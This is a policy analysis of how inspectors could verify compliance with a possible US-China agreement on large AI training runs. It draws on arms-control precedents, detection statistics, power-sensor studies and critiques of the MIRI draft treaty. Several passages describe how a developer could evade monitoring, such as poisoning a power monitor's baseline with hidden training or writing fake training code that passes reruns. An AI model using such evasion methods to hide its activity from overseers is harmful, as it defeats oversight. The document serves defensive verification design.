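The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection hard to block. Its Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the ground that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

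Still, no state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. The United States, Britain and France responded with air strikes. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and calls this "uncharted territory" more than twenty years after the convention took effect.

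The voting rule can't explain this, because Syria's ally Russia could not have assembled three-quarters of the council. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, offers a political explanation: states do not make formal challenges when the violator's patron is a great power. An accuser may also hold back because it may have to reveal how it learned of the site, because the accused can claim to have been cleared if inspectors find nothing, and because the accused may respond with its own challenge. All of these reasons would be stronger between the United States and China, where the suspect would itself be a great power.

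There is also little precedent for challenges between two rivals acting alone. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. International bodies ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms that provided for challenges, but only 21% of all mechanisms. In bilateral agreements, the parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. The sample of 13 is small, and it reflects what treaties provide for, which may differ from what inspectors did. Still, it suggests that states find an accusation easier to handle when a third party carries out the inspection.

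Under New START, each side could make a fixed number of visits a year to the other's declared bases without giving a reason, so an inspection did not accuse the host of a violation. For declared AI sites, this model is probably better than any challenge procedure. It is harder to extend to undeclared sites, because no government will let a rival pick buildings at random across its territory.

### Automatic triggers

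Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, imagine a new international organisation with a monitoring network that collects information on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements companies volunteer. An anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an on-site inspection, without any state having to accuse another. States could still request inspections, and the largest facilities would also get routine ones.

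The proposal deals directly with the political problem but leaves the calibration of the triggers, which is most of the difficulty, to later work. Suppose an inspectorate runs one automatic test a day on each of 50 declared sites. If the test raises a false alarm once in 1,000 times, the inspectorate will get about 18 false alarms a year, nearly the whole MIRI quota for one country. At a rate of one in 100, it will get about 180. Data centres produce odd readings for innocent reasons, such as a failed cooling system or the loss of a large customer. A very cautious threshold would reduce false alarms, but a cheating developer could learn from it how much it could safely hide.

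A two-step trigger would help. The first alarm requires the host to explain within 24 hours, and inspectors visit only if the explanation fails to match the records. Some events are clear enough to justify skipping the first step:

- a recording device goes silent for more than an hour
- a recount finds fewer chips than the register lists
- a developer releases a model that matches no declared run

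Faults that both sides can observe are easier to agree on as grounds for an unscheduled inspection than a statistical anomaly. Inspections that follow from such faults should not count against the quota of visits, because a host could otherwise use up the quota with a series of minor faults.

Automatic triggers work best at declared sites, where inspectors know what normal operation looks like. For undeclared sites, power-grid data might reveal a large building with no obvious purpose, but someone would still have to decide whether to inspect it. The government being inspected would also have to trust the data. The United States is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors because of a reading from a Chinese-built meter unless its own engineers have examined the meter first. Automatic triggers can reduce the number of accusations states have to make, but an agreement will still need a procedure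 for formal challenges.

### When the host refuses

A host rarely refuses outright and is more likely to argue that the request is an abuse, that the building has a military use, or that the inspectors could get their answer another way. The developer may also refuse while the government says it is doing its best. Since the agreement binds the state, the clause should treat the developer's refusal as the state's own.

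The three precedents then leave the decision to different bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. Under the Iran deal, five of the eight members could settle a dispute, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Neither arrangement works in an agreement between two parties, because there are no other members to vote.

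In the MIRI draft, much depends on what happens in a deadlock. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about whether a monitored run may start, it does not start, which is the cautious outcome. If the two governments disagree about a challenge inspection, the inspection does not happen, which favours the suspected party. The draft also requires chips to be powered off when the Coalition Technical Body cannot verify what they are doing. This could apply after a refused inspection, but each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so a country could block the shutdown of its own chips. The remaining option is the article on protective actions, which range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes. An agreement should include steps that can be taken after a blocked vote and before military strikes.

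One option is a small standing panel, with one technical expert named by each party and a third from another country whom both have accepted in advance. It would decide a narrow question, namely whether the host's alternative would answer the inspectors' question as well as entry would:

A host that objects to a challenge must do so within 12 hours and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. If the inspectorate rejects the offer, the panel decides within 48 hours of the challenge. If the panel reaches no decision, the inspection goes ahead. In every case inspectors enter, or the host carries out the approved alternative, within 72 hours of the challenge.

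Seventy-two hours is long enough for the reference cluster to complete an entire covered run. But it is short compared with the five days allowed for chemical sites or the 24 days in Iran, and a much shorter period may be unrealistic if a court has to issue a warrant. The US government might see the third expert as a step towards the global governance that Kratsios rejected. The parties could do without a panel by agreeing that if one side refuses an inspection, the other may refuse one too. That would deter a country that values being able to inspect the other, but a country that had decided to cheat would be glad to see the inspections end.

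### Whether training pauses during a dispute

If the run continues while the parties argue over access, the host gains from every day of delay. The run can finish before inspectors see it, and the developer then has the model whatever the inspectors conclude. Pausing the run during the dispute removes the incentive to delay and is technically simple, since training can resume from a checkpoint. Inspectors could confirm the pause within minutes from the site's power readings.

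But an automatic pause would let a government slow its rival's best developer just by making accusations. Twenty challenges a year with a three-day pause each would stop a site for 60 days, half the length of pre-training in the reference run. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with abuse afterwards, when the Executive Council reviews whether the request was justified and may make the accuser pay some of the cost. That would do little to deter a government that only wanted the delay.

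The better rule is to pause training only if the host refuses access. Training continues for the first 72 hours under the freeze on deletions and copying, and the developer files a fingerprint of each new checkpoint as usual. If by then inspectors have not entered and the host has not carried out an approved alternative, all training at the site stops until one of the two happens. A challenge alone therefore does not interrupt training, and a host that believes it has nothing to hide can avoid the pause by letting inspectors in. The rule should be stricter for an undeclared site. Because the host has not disclosed what the chips are for, it should have to switch them off as soon as it receives the challenge, unless it can show at once that they run something like a hospital or a power grid.

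Stopping training does not prevent a developer from using a finished model internally. If the dispute concerns a finished model, the equivalent step is to stop staff from using the disputed checkpoint for further AI development until inspectors get their answer. Inspectors would find that much harder to confirm than a pause in training, because the cluster would keep running other work and its power use might barely change.

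## Continuous presence or periodic visits

Pre-training on the reference run lasts 120 days, and short-notice visits cover only the days when inspectors are on site. To cover the rest, the parties can station inspectors at the site, send them at intervals, or install continuously recording instruments and send inspectors when a reading looks wrong.

### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector at the reference site might start the day by comparing the overnight power readings with the chip-hour register. The inspector would then walk through part of one hall to check serial numbers and the seals on recording devices, ask the operations staff about any restart, and note the fingerprint of the newest checkpoint. In the afternoon, the inspector might watch a delivery of replacement servers.

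Resident inspectors would do a lot of counting. The cluster has 12,500 servers, so an inspector who checked 100 a day would need 125 days to check them all, which is longer than pre-training. Random sampling works much better. If 1% of the servers were missing, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing server, and three days of such checks would have a 95% chance.

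Resident inspectors are good at catching physical changes, such as an undeclared hall starting to draw power or servers being removed at night. They also need no notice, because they are already there. But a rack running an undeclared training job looks and sounds much like a rack running the declared one, so residents who only walk the aisles would miss the most important breach.

Resident inspectors would also have to work in shifts. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Leave, illness, training and handovers bring the number to about five. A campus with two vehicle gates and a control room would need about 15 people to keep one inspector at each.

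### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The best precedent for resident inspectors from a rival power is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports that 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to monitor the exits of the Hercules factory. The plant had made Pershing II missiles, which the treaty banned. About 30 Americans lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, that had made the Soviet SS-20. For 13 years, inspectors at each plant checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The United States in particular had insisted on these permanent posts, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

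The inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but, as Scher and colleagues note, could not enter the trucks or the plants. Both factories therefore avoided most of the exposure that resident inspectors would otherwise bring. The arrangement worked because the banned missile was many metres long and had to leave through a gate. An AI agreement could copy it to control hardware, with resident inspectors logging every server that enters or leaves. It could not rely on gate checks to control training, because a prohibited run can take place entirely inside the building and the finished model can leave over a cable.

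The treaty also let each side make surprise inspections of the other's missile sites until 2001, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported at the time. Each government therefore used both methods, stationing residents at one factory and sending visitors to the other sites.

Setup was slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the Soviet site commander in Utah met American officials daily in the first weeks to discuss procedures, site preparation and housing, and some of these questions took more than a year to settle. Problems that people on site could not solve went to their governments and then to a joint commission in Geneva. The two countries signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures only in December 1989.

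The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine the Americans had built to look inside railway cars as they left Votkinsk. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready. A missile left the plant during the argument, which Lifflander (2015) describes as a rare low point for the treaty. The Americans then agreed to technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

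Monitoring had by then been under way for about 20 months. The reference run takes nine months from the first day of training to release. If inspectors negotiated their equipment at that pace, the developer would release the model before they finished, so the parties need to approve and install the instruments before the first covered run. The agreement should also specify what happens when an instrument fails. A sensible default is to let inspectors stay in the affected hall round the clock until the instrument works again.

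### Reactors and slaughterhouses

Governments also keep inspectors inside private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may slaughter animals only when federal inspectors are on site. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for continuous monitoring of data centres.

A reactor's two resident inspectors cannot fill even one round-the-clock post, so they are there to know the plant well, and the operator's own instruments have to cover the hours when they are away. Under the meat rule, slaughter cannot take place without an inspector present. For a four-month training run, the reactor model is a better fit for ordinary days and the meat rule for a few critical steps.

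Both are also domestic arrangements, in which the inspectors work for the government that regulates the business. A reactor operator does not expect resident inspectors to pass its designs to a competitor, but an AI developer with Chinese or American officials on site would worry about this every day. Residents can learn a good deal from ordinary contact, including which experiments have gone badly and who has stopped coming to work.

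### Periodic visits

A visiting team of four might spend three days at the reference site. On the first day, the inspectors would count a random sample of servers and check seals. On the second, they would compare the training logs with power readings and with the checkpoint fingerprints the developer has already filed. On the third, they might watch the developer rerun a short stretch of training from an old checkpoint to see whether it produces the next checkpoint on file.

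Visits catch missing chips, broken seals and gaps in records. They miss anything that starts and finishes between two visits without leaving a trace. The risk is easy to calculate. If a breach lasts *d* days and inspectors can see it only during those days, a visit on a random day of pre-training misses it with probability 1 − *d*/120. The chance that at least one of *n* random visits catches it is therefore:

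1 − (1 − *d*/120)^*n*

The full reference cluster can perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, comfortably more than a covered run requires. The table gives the chance of catching a five-day breach, first when it leaves no trace afterward and then when records keep the evidence visible for 30 more days, which raises *d* to 35.

| Random visits in 120 days | No trace after the breach ends | Evidence lasts 30 more days |
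|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 75% |
| 12 | 40% | 98% |
| 30 | 72% | over 99% |

Reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 71 visits without records, or nine with them. Requiring records to be kept for 30 days would therefore raise the chance of detection far more than any realistic increase in the number of visits.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The visit days are random and independent of one another, and the developer cannot predict them.
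- The records are complete, and nobody has altered them.
- Inspectors recognise the breach whenever they are on site while it is visible. If they notice it only half the time, 12 visits without records have a 22% chance of success instead of 40%.
- The whole visible period falls within the 120 days. A breach that ends on day 115 leaves evidence until day 145, so inspections that stop with pre-training would lose most of the benefit.

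Inspectorates like to spread random visits evenly, for instance by choosing one random day in each 30-day period, but this makes the visits easier to predict. If the visit comes on day 3, the developer knows that nobody will return before day 31. Drawing each date independently avoids this, but it will sometimes put two visits in one week and then none for two months, and managers have to resist evening out the schedule.

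Advance notice is a bigger problem. A developer can replace one computation with another in minutes, so even two hours' warning lets it end the breach before inspectors arrive. The "without traces" column therefore applies only to unannounced visits, or to breaches that take a long time to undo, such as installing extra hardware. Announced visits can detect a software breach only through records.

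The length of a breach also depends on how much of the cluster the developer diverts. A hidden run of 7 million chip-hours, the trigger proposed for covered runs, would occupy all 100,000 chips for about three days, and there is a 26% chance that at least one of twelve random visits would fall in that time. If the developer used only 5% of the chips, the run would take 58 days and at least one visit would almost certainly coincide with it, but the inspectors would have to notice the 5,000 chips running it among 95,000 doing permitted work. Inspectors therefore need a careful audit of the chip-hour register to catch slow breaches and continuous monitoring to catch fast ones.

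### Instruments, with people on call

Under the third model, most inspectors work off site. A duty officer in a monitoring centre watches power readings, camera images and the status of seals and cable recorders from several sites. If a reading falls outside the agreed range, the officer checks the other instruments, asks the operator for an explanation and, if the explanation doesn't account for the reading, sends a team. One round-the-clock desk still needs five people, but it can cover many sites.

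The IAEA already combines periodic visits with continuous monitoring by instruments. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. A seal is a tag that shows whether anyone has opened a container or a door. The agency makes about 3,000 inspections and similar checks a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of just over two per facility, so it relies on instruments for most of the time in between. These instruments suit nuclear material because it is heavy and rarely moves. In a data centre, cameras and seals would show whether staff had moved servers, but not whether they had changed the software.

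Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other, based on the 99 verification mechanisms in Uppsala University's database. Their proposed monitoring network for AI also relies mainly on remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. The ratio is uncertain because international bodies ran only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms. The difference may also reflect what those bodies monitor. The nuclear test-ban organisation, for example, has 337 monitoring facilities because an explosion can happen anywhere and instruments can detect it from far away.

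The two countries most likely to start an AI agreement would probably inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues find that mutual inspection is the norm in bilateral treaties and accounts for 53% of the mechanisms even in multilateral ones. They also find that states inspecting each other tend to get deep access to particular items, while international bodies get broader access to whole areas. Deep, narrow access would suit an agreement covering a few declared training runs fairly well.

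Bilateral treaties used instruments, usually with people beside them. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, START I let the inspecting country install its own equipment at monitored plants, including television cameras at the gate, and store spare parts there. The spare parts clause is worth copying because without it, a host could keep a broken camera out of service for weeks by holding a replacement at customs. In the Uppsala data, only bilateral treaties forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance, or concealment from them. An AI agreement could add both bans with little extra burden, so that a host may not, for example, disguise the heat from a data centre's cooling system.

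Daley imagines a US-China secretariat of this kind. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access only when the evidence pointed to a breach. The host would see far fewer foreign officials than under a resident scheme. The drawback is that the arrangement would depend on the monitoring instruments working.

### What monitoring hardware can do in late 2026

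Most proposals still rely heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals: seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and only four include verification devices on or beside the chips. This is because, as Scher and Thiergart explained in 2024, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras at once, while most of the technical methods needed years of research. Two years later, power sensors have made the clearest progress of these methods.

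In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of current that the declared work produced, in this case idling and inference, and raised an alarm whenever the current departed from it. The program needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

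That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable at the reference site. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours comes to more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce an alarm every five or six minutes. The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector.

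The monitoring is most vulnerable while the baseline is being recorded. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the declared work, the monitor learns to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, the alarm threshold was set from 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples (90 seconds) of training completely hid one kind of concealed training. Checking the monitor with openly run training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still flagged open training. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the baseline recording closely, with some assurance about the software as well as a view of the rack.

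A meter for a whole building is easier to install than a sensor on every chip. During large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. It detected nearly all undisguised training and, over a day, most of the runs with the best disguise they found. That disguise also made training much less efficient. However, the data came from a simulated data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would be mistaken for training.

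Both power studies test for training at a site that should be doing inference. That test is appropriate under a ban, or for the halls that serve customers. At the reference site, the declared work is training, so the instrument would have to distinguish the declared run from a different one. Kimpson's method might extend to this by using the declared run as the baseline, but the experiment did not try it.

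Other devices are less far along. The cable recorders that Cankaya and colleagues designed have not been built, even as a demonstration. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes recorders on a data centre's outside connections as the most practical kind, because those cables carry relatively little data. Covering the much heavier traffic between chips would probably mean phasing recorders in. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies partly on physical monitoring to keep such devices secure, so people or equipment would still have to watch them. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has announced a tool for locating its chips but no start date, and the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It could show that a chip had left the region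 but not that it had moved to the next hall.

An inspectorate that began work in early 2027 could install cameras, seals and building-level power meters straight away, but it would need people for most other tasks. David (in Somerville) likewise expects that a treaty signed today to pause training would have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites.

### Article VII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft takes the same view of the technology and, in Article VII, requires parties to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods, which may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of the work done, reruns of that work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods are inadequate and the operator has to power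 off the chips, inspectors or approved devices must keep verifying that they stay off.

The technical body may also limit what chips can do, which makes verification easier. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A cluster with slow cables could still serve customers but would be poorly suited to training a large model. This limit suits a ban on large training runs. An agreement that permits large runs could use it only in halls reserved for inference, because it would make the reference run impractical.

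Scher and colleagues argue that today's remote monitoring probably has security holes that chip owners could exploit. Until it matures, they see two options, which are to monitor chips continuously on site or to keep them switched off. The number of inspectors needed for continuous monitoring depends on how concentrated the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At 10,000 chips per site, there would be about 2,000 sites, and staffing one round-the-clock post at each would take 10,000 inspectors. At 100,000 chips per site, it would take about 1,000 inspectors. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors. The draft partly addresses this problem by letting the technical body require parties to move their chips into fewer facilities.

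Under Article VII, a sensitive site such as a military or intelligence data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Hosts will like this, but it relies on the least mature methods at the sites where a government would have the best chance of hiding a run. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that unequal rules could look unfair. It would be safer to accept fewer inspectors at a sensitive site only if some of its chips stay off, since inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power much more easily than they can tell what kind of work it is doing.

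### Familiarity and rotation

A resident inspector who has watched a cluster for two months knows how often it fails and which explanations for a failure are plausible. A newcomer may suspect every restart or none. But familiarity also makes it harder to accuse the hosts. Lifflander describes friendships and even marriages between INF inspectors and their hosts. Those relationships probably helped the treaty run smoothly, and the inspectors' task at the gate was simple enough for a colleague to check. Inspecting a data centre depends more on judgment, and a resident who likes the operations manager may too easily accept that a disk failure caused a gap in the logs.

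At Votkinsk, a new American team rotated in every 15 days for the first six weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, until contractor staff began to arrive for longer stays. Fifteen days would be too short for an AI site, because an inspector might need that long just to learn the developer's systems. It seems better to keep the same residents for a whole run and then move them to another developer. A separate team should make the random visits and repeat some of the residents' checks without first seeing their notes. If the two sets of results differ, either the developer or a resident would need to explain why.

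An AI inspectorate should move its inspectors between sites often but not limit how long they serve. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame that limit for a steady loss of expertise. Such losses would do more harm to an AI inspectorate, because developers pay far better.

Reciprocity is another constraint. The INF sites had equal numbers of inspectors, and two principles guided American answers to Soviet requests: equal treatment and adherence to the treaty. If one country has twice as many large sites as the other, equal numbers of resident inspectors will leave it with half as many per site. The parties could instead agree on a number for each covered run, although the country with more runs would then have to admit more of its rival's officials.

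### When somebody has to be there

Most days of a training run are uneventful, and a person adds little to what good instruments record. Four moments are different.

At the start of the run, inspectors count the chips, witness the baseline recordings for the power sensors and take the fingerprint of the first checkpoint. An error in any of these steps carries through the whole run.

A change in training method, such as using a new kind of data or splitting the work among chips differently, alters the power and network patterns. The old baseline then no longer fits, and a developer could cite the change to explain away almost any anomaly.

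A restart gives the developer a chance to substitute a different model or bring in training done elsewhere. Hardware faults cause too many restarts on a cluster of this size for inspectors to attend them all. Inspectors could attend only restarts that follow a stop of more than 12 hours or resume from a checkpoint more than a day old, and use the instruments to monitor the rest.

At the end of the run, inspectors take the fingerprint of the final checkpoint, which they will need for later checks of post-training and internal use. They also confirm that the chips are now being used for declared work.

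A rule like the one for slaughterhouses would fit these moments, with one change. If work could never proceed without inspectors, a rival could stop a run by sending nobody. A workable clause might read:

> The developer gives 48 hours' notice before a covered run starts or ends, before a planned change of method, and before a restart that inspectors may attend. The work may go ahead at the stated time even if no inspector has arrived, provided all agreed instruments are recording. If an unplanned stop makes 48 hours' notice impossible, the developer notifies the residents at once and may restart after four hours.

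For the reference run, this suggests a mixed arrangement. Two resident inspectors would work ordinary days, as at an American reactor, and attend the critical moments. Staff at a monitoring desk shared with other sites would watch the instruments at night. A separate team of four would make at least four random visits during pre-training, which gives about a 75% chance of catching a five-day breach if records survive for 30 days. The arrangement would need 11 people, five of whom also serve other sites, compared with the 30 who guarded each missile plant. Until instruments can reliably distinguish one training run from another, a cautious government might reasonably ask for nine visits, which would raise the chance to 95%.

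## What inspectors may examine and what the host may withhold

Inspectors learn little on site if the developer chooses which files to show them. A clause granting access to "relevant information" in effect gives the developer that choice, because the two sides will disagree from the first day about what is relevant. Listing each item and setting the depth of access to it is safer.

### Seven items to name

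| Item | Question it answers | Secret it exposes | Least access that answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Did the declared method produce the model? | Techniques that make training cheaper or better | Fingerprint of the version that ran, automated checks, supervised viewing of parts |
| Training data | Did the developer train on what it declared? | Sources, filtering, customers' and private data | Fingerprint of the whole set, random extracts, automated statistics |
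| Configuration and change logs | Did the run change after the declaration? | Settings and failed attempts | Supervised viewing of dates and types of change, with settings only for sampled entries |
| Compute logs | How large was the run, and did another share the chips? | Efficiency of the cluster, pace of experiments | Totals for each job, compared with power readings |
| Checkpoints | Did the declared run produce this model? | The model itself | Fingerprints, and reruns of short stretches in a secure facility |
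| Safety-test results | Did the developer run the agreed tests, and what happened? | Weaknesses that an attacker could use | Scores from tests that inspectors watch, plus a few transcripts |
| Physical cluster | Are the declared chips here, and no others? | Layout, suppliers, security | Escorted walks and random checks of serial numbers |

Training code needs more than a fingerprint, because a dishonest program can pass a rerun. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that simply copies finished parameters out of a data file. Inspectors who reran it would get exactly the checkpoint they expected. As a defence, they suggest requiring every update to have the standard form:

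W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here W(i) is the set of parameters after step i, g(i) is the gradient (how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter), and u is a short, simple rule. The inspectors' own software connects the pieces and stops each piece from reading anything else. This software can check most of the program without a person reading it. The part that computes the model's predictions still needs a close look, but it also contains much of the design that the developer wants to hide.

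Inspectors can't read all the training data. If the reference run trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, it would use about 34 trillion tokens, which would take an inspector 93,000 years to read at a million tokens a day. Checking random extracts works much better. Suppose the developer divides the data into blocks of a million tokens, fingerprints each block, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until one remains, and files that final fingerprint before training starts. Inspectors can later name any block, and the developer can use less than a kilobyte of extra fingerprints to prove that it belonged to the original set. If undeclared material made up 0.1% of the blocks, a random sample of 3,000 blocks would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Software could also compare the text's word frequencies with those typical of the declared types of data, or measure how well an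 existing model predicts the text.

A fingerprint can reveal the contents of a short record. If a log entry can only be "pass" or "fail", anyone can fingerprint both words and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a random string to each short record before fingerprinting it, and keep the string for the inspectors.

In a safety test, both the developer and the inspectors have information to keep secret. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train the model to answer them, so inspectors should bring some questions that the developer sees only after the test.

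### Why a shroud is not enough

In nuclear inspections under managed access, a host can cover a sensitive component to hide its shape while inspectors measure its length or radiation through the cover. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a case under the INF Treaty. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from a closed canister, because the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads.

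The host can shroud part of a data centre, for example by covering the cabling on unrelated racks while inspectors count servers. But for most of the items in the table, the file that inspectors need as evidence also contains what the host wants to keep secret. A checkpoint proves what the run produced because it is the run's output, and the change log that shows whether the developer kept to its declaration would also show a rival which settings worked.

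*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study for AI treaties, lists protecting sensitive information as a likely similarity between the two fields. It also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons while AI security remains a fairly low priority. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on its comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A training cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

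### How transparency can weaken the host

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating alone can't explain why states seldom limit their weapons, since a state could always prove its compliance by opening its territory. But opening its territory also reveals its weaknesses. A deal has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating while keeping enough secret to leave the host safe, and sometimes no level of access does both.

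Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with having no deal, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from getting caught or revealing the new weapon, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose λ is 10%, G is four times S, k is zero and δ is 1. The deal then holds only if τ is at least one third.

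Inspectors might succeed where intelligence agencies can't, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, admitting them can also leave the host worse off in any later conflict and the other side better off. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Although Iraq had nothing to hide in the 1990s, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

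Daley applies the argument to AI training. An inspector checking whether a run stayed below a threshold could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of totals shows the pace of a developer's experiments. Better analytical tools help inspectors detect violations, but they also expose more of this information. The host then restricts access, which makes the other side less certain, so it demands more access.

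Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to compliance, and how much the other side's spies already know. A check that revealed only whether the host had complied might involve no trade-off. This is a fair reply in principle, and it makes the choice of method as important as the list of items.

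### Article IV.2 of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft mostly relies on supervised access instead. Article IV.2 applies to runs above 10^22 FLOP and sets out the following procedure, in the text by Scher and colleagues:

1. Before the run, the party reports all training code, all training data and an estimate of total FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body may ask for any further documents.
2. The body's staff get supervised access to the data, on site or through an approved secure method. Logs record who looked at what, and safeguards prevent copying. If access is insufficient, the body may refuse the run.
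3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site confirm that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must approve the run in writing, and either may demand changes.
4. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away.
5. During the run, the party hands over checkpoints on request, including the final model.
6. If monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the body may order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs.

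The article leaves the initial details of monitoring during the run to an annex, including how often inspectors may ask for checkpoints and where they may keep them. It sets no retention period and does not define "worrisome" behaviour. It does not mention compute logs or safety tests, although other articles deal with chip use and model evaluation.

Article IV.2 and Article X together create the most serious problem. Inspectors may not carry data out of the building, but the technical body can request the checkpoints, and Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American developer that handed over its final model would therefore be giving it to the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer would be giving its model to the American government. That may be tolerable under a ban, but no leading developer would accept it in an agreement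 that permits large runs. The simplest fix is to replace "provide checkpoints" with "provide fingerprints of checkpoints, and make the checkpoints available for agreed tests at a secure facility".

Supervised viewing is worth keeping. According to the drafters' notes, its safeguards should protect personal and health records, classified material, trade secrets and banking data. But an inspector who is prevented from copying a file can still remember what it contains, and even one line of code may reveal a technique that would save a rival months of work.

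### Methods that return only an answer

Confidential computing is the most developed way to have software, rather than a person, examine a file. The processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. As the United Nations brief describes it, the developer and evaluator agree on the code, each supplies private inputs, and they learn only the final result. For example, the code could run a safety test on a checkpoint and return one score. The brief warns that this protection is probably not secure against every state, which is a serious weakness when one party is a state with a strong intelligence service. For the most sensitive work, it suggests that the parties could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. They would then rely on guards from both sides instead of a chip's protections.

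Some questions are too vague for ordinary software to answer, such as whether a change to the training data was "minor". For these, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads the hidden files, answers true-or-false questions about them and signs the results. Limiting the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session, or roughly 80 true-or-false answers. At that rate, stealing a 4-terabyte checkpoint would take 400 billion sessions. But a rival could learn from one answer whether a developer uses a particular technique, and 80 well-chosen questions might reveal most of a training method. The parties should therefore agree in advance on the questions as well as their number. In one version of the system, the auditor runs on an outside AI company's model, so the data's owner must trust that company with some of the contents. In a US-China agreement, that company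 could easily be a competitor.

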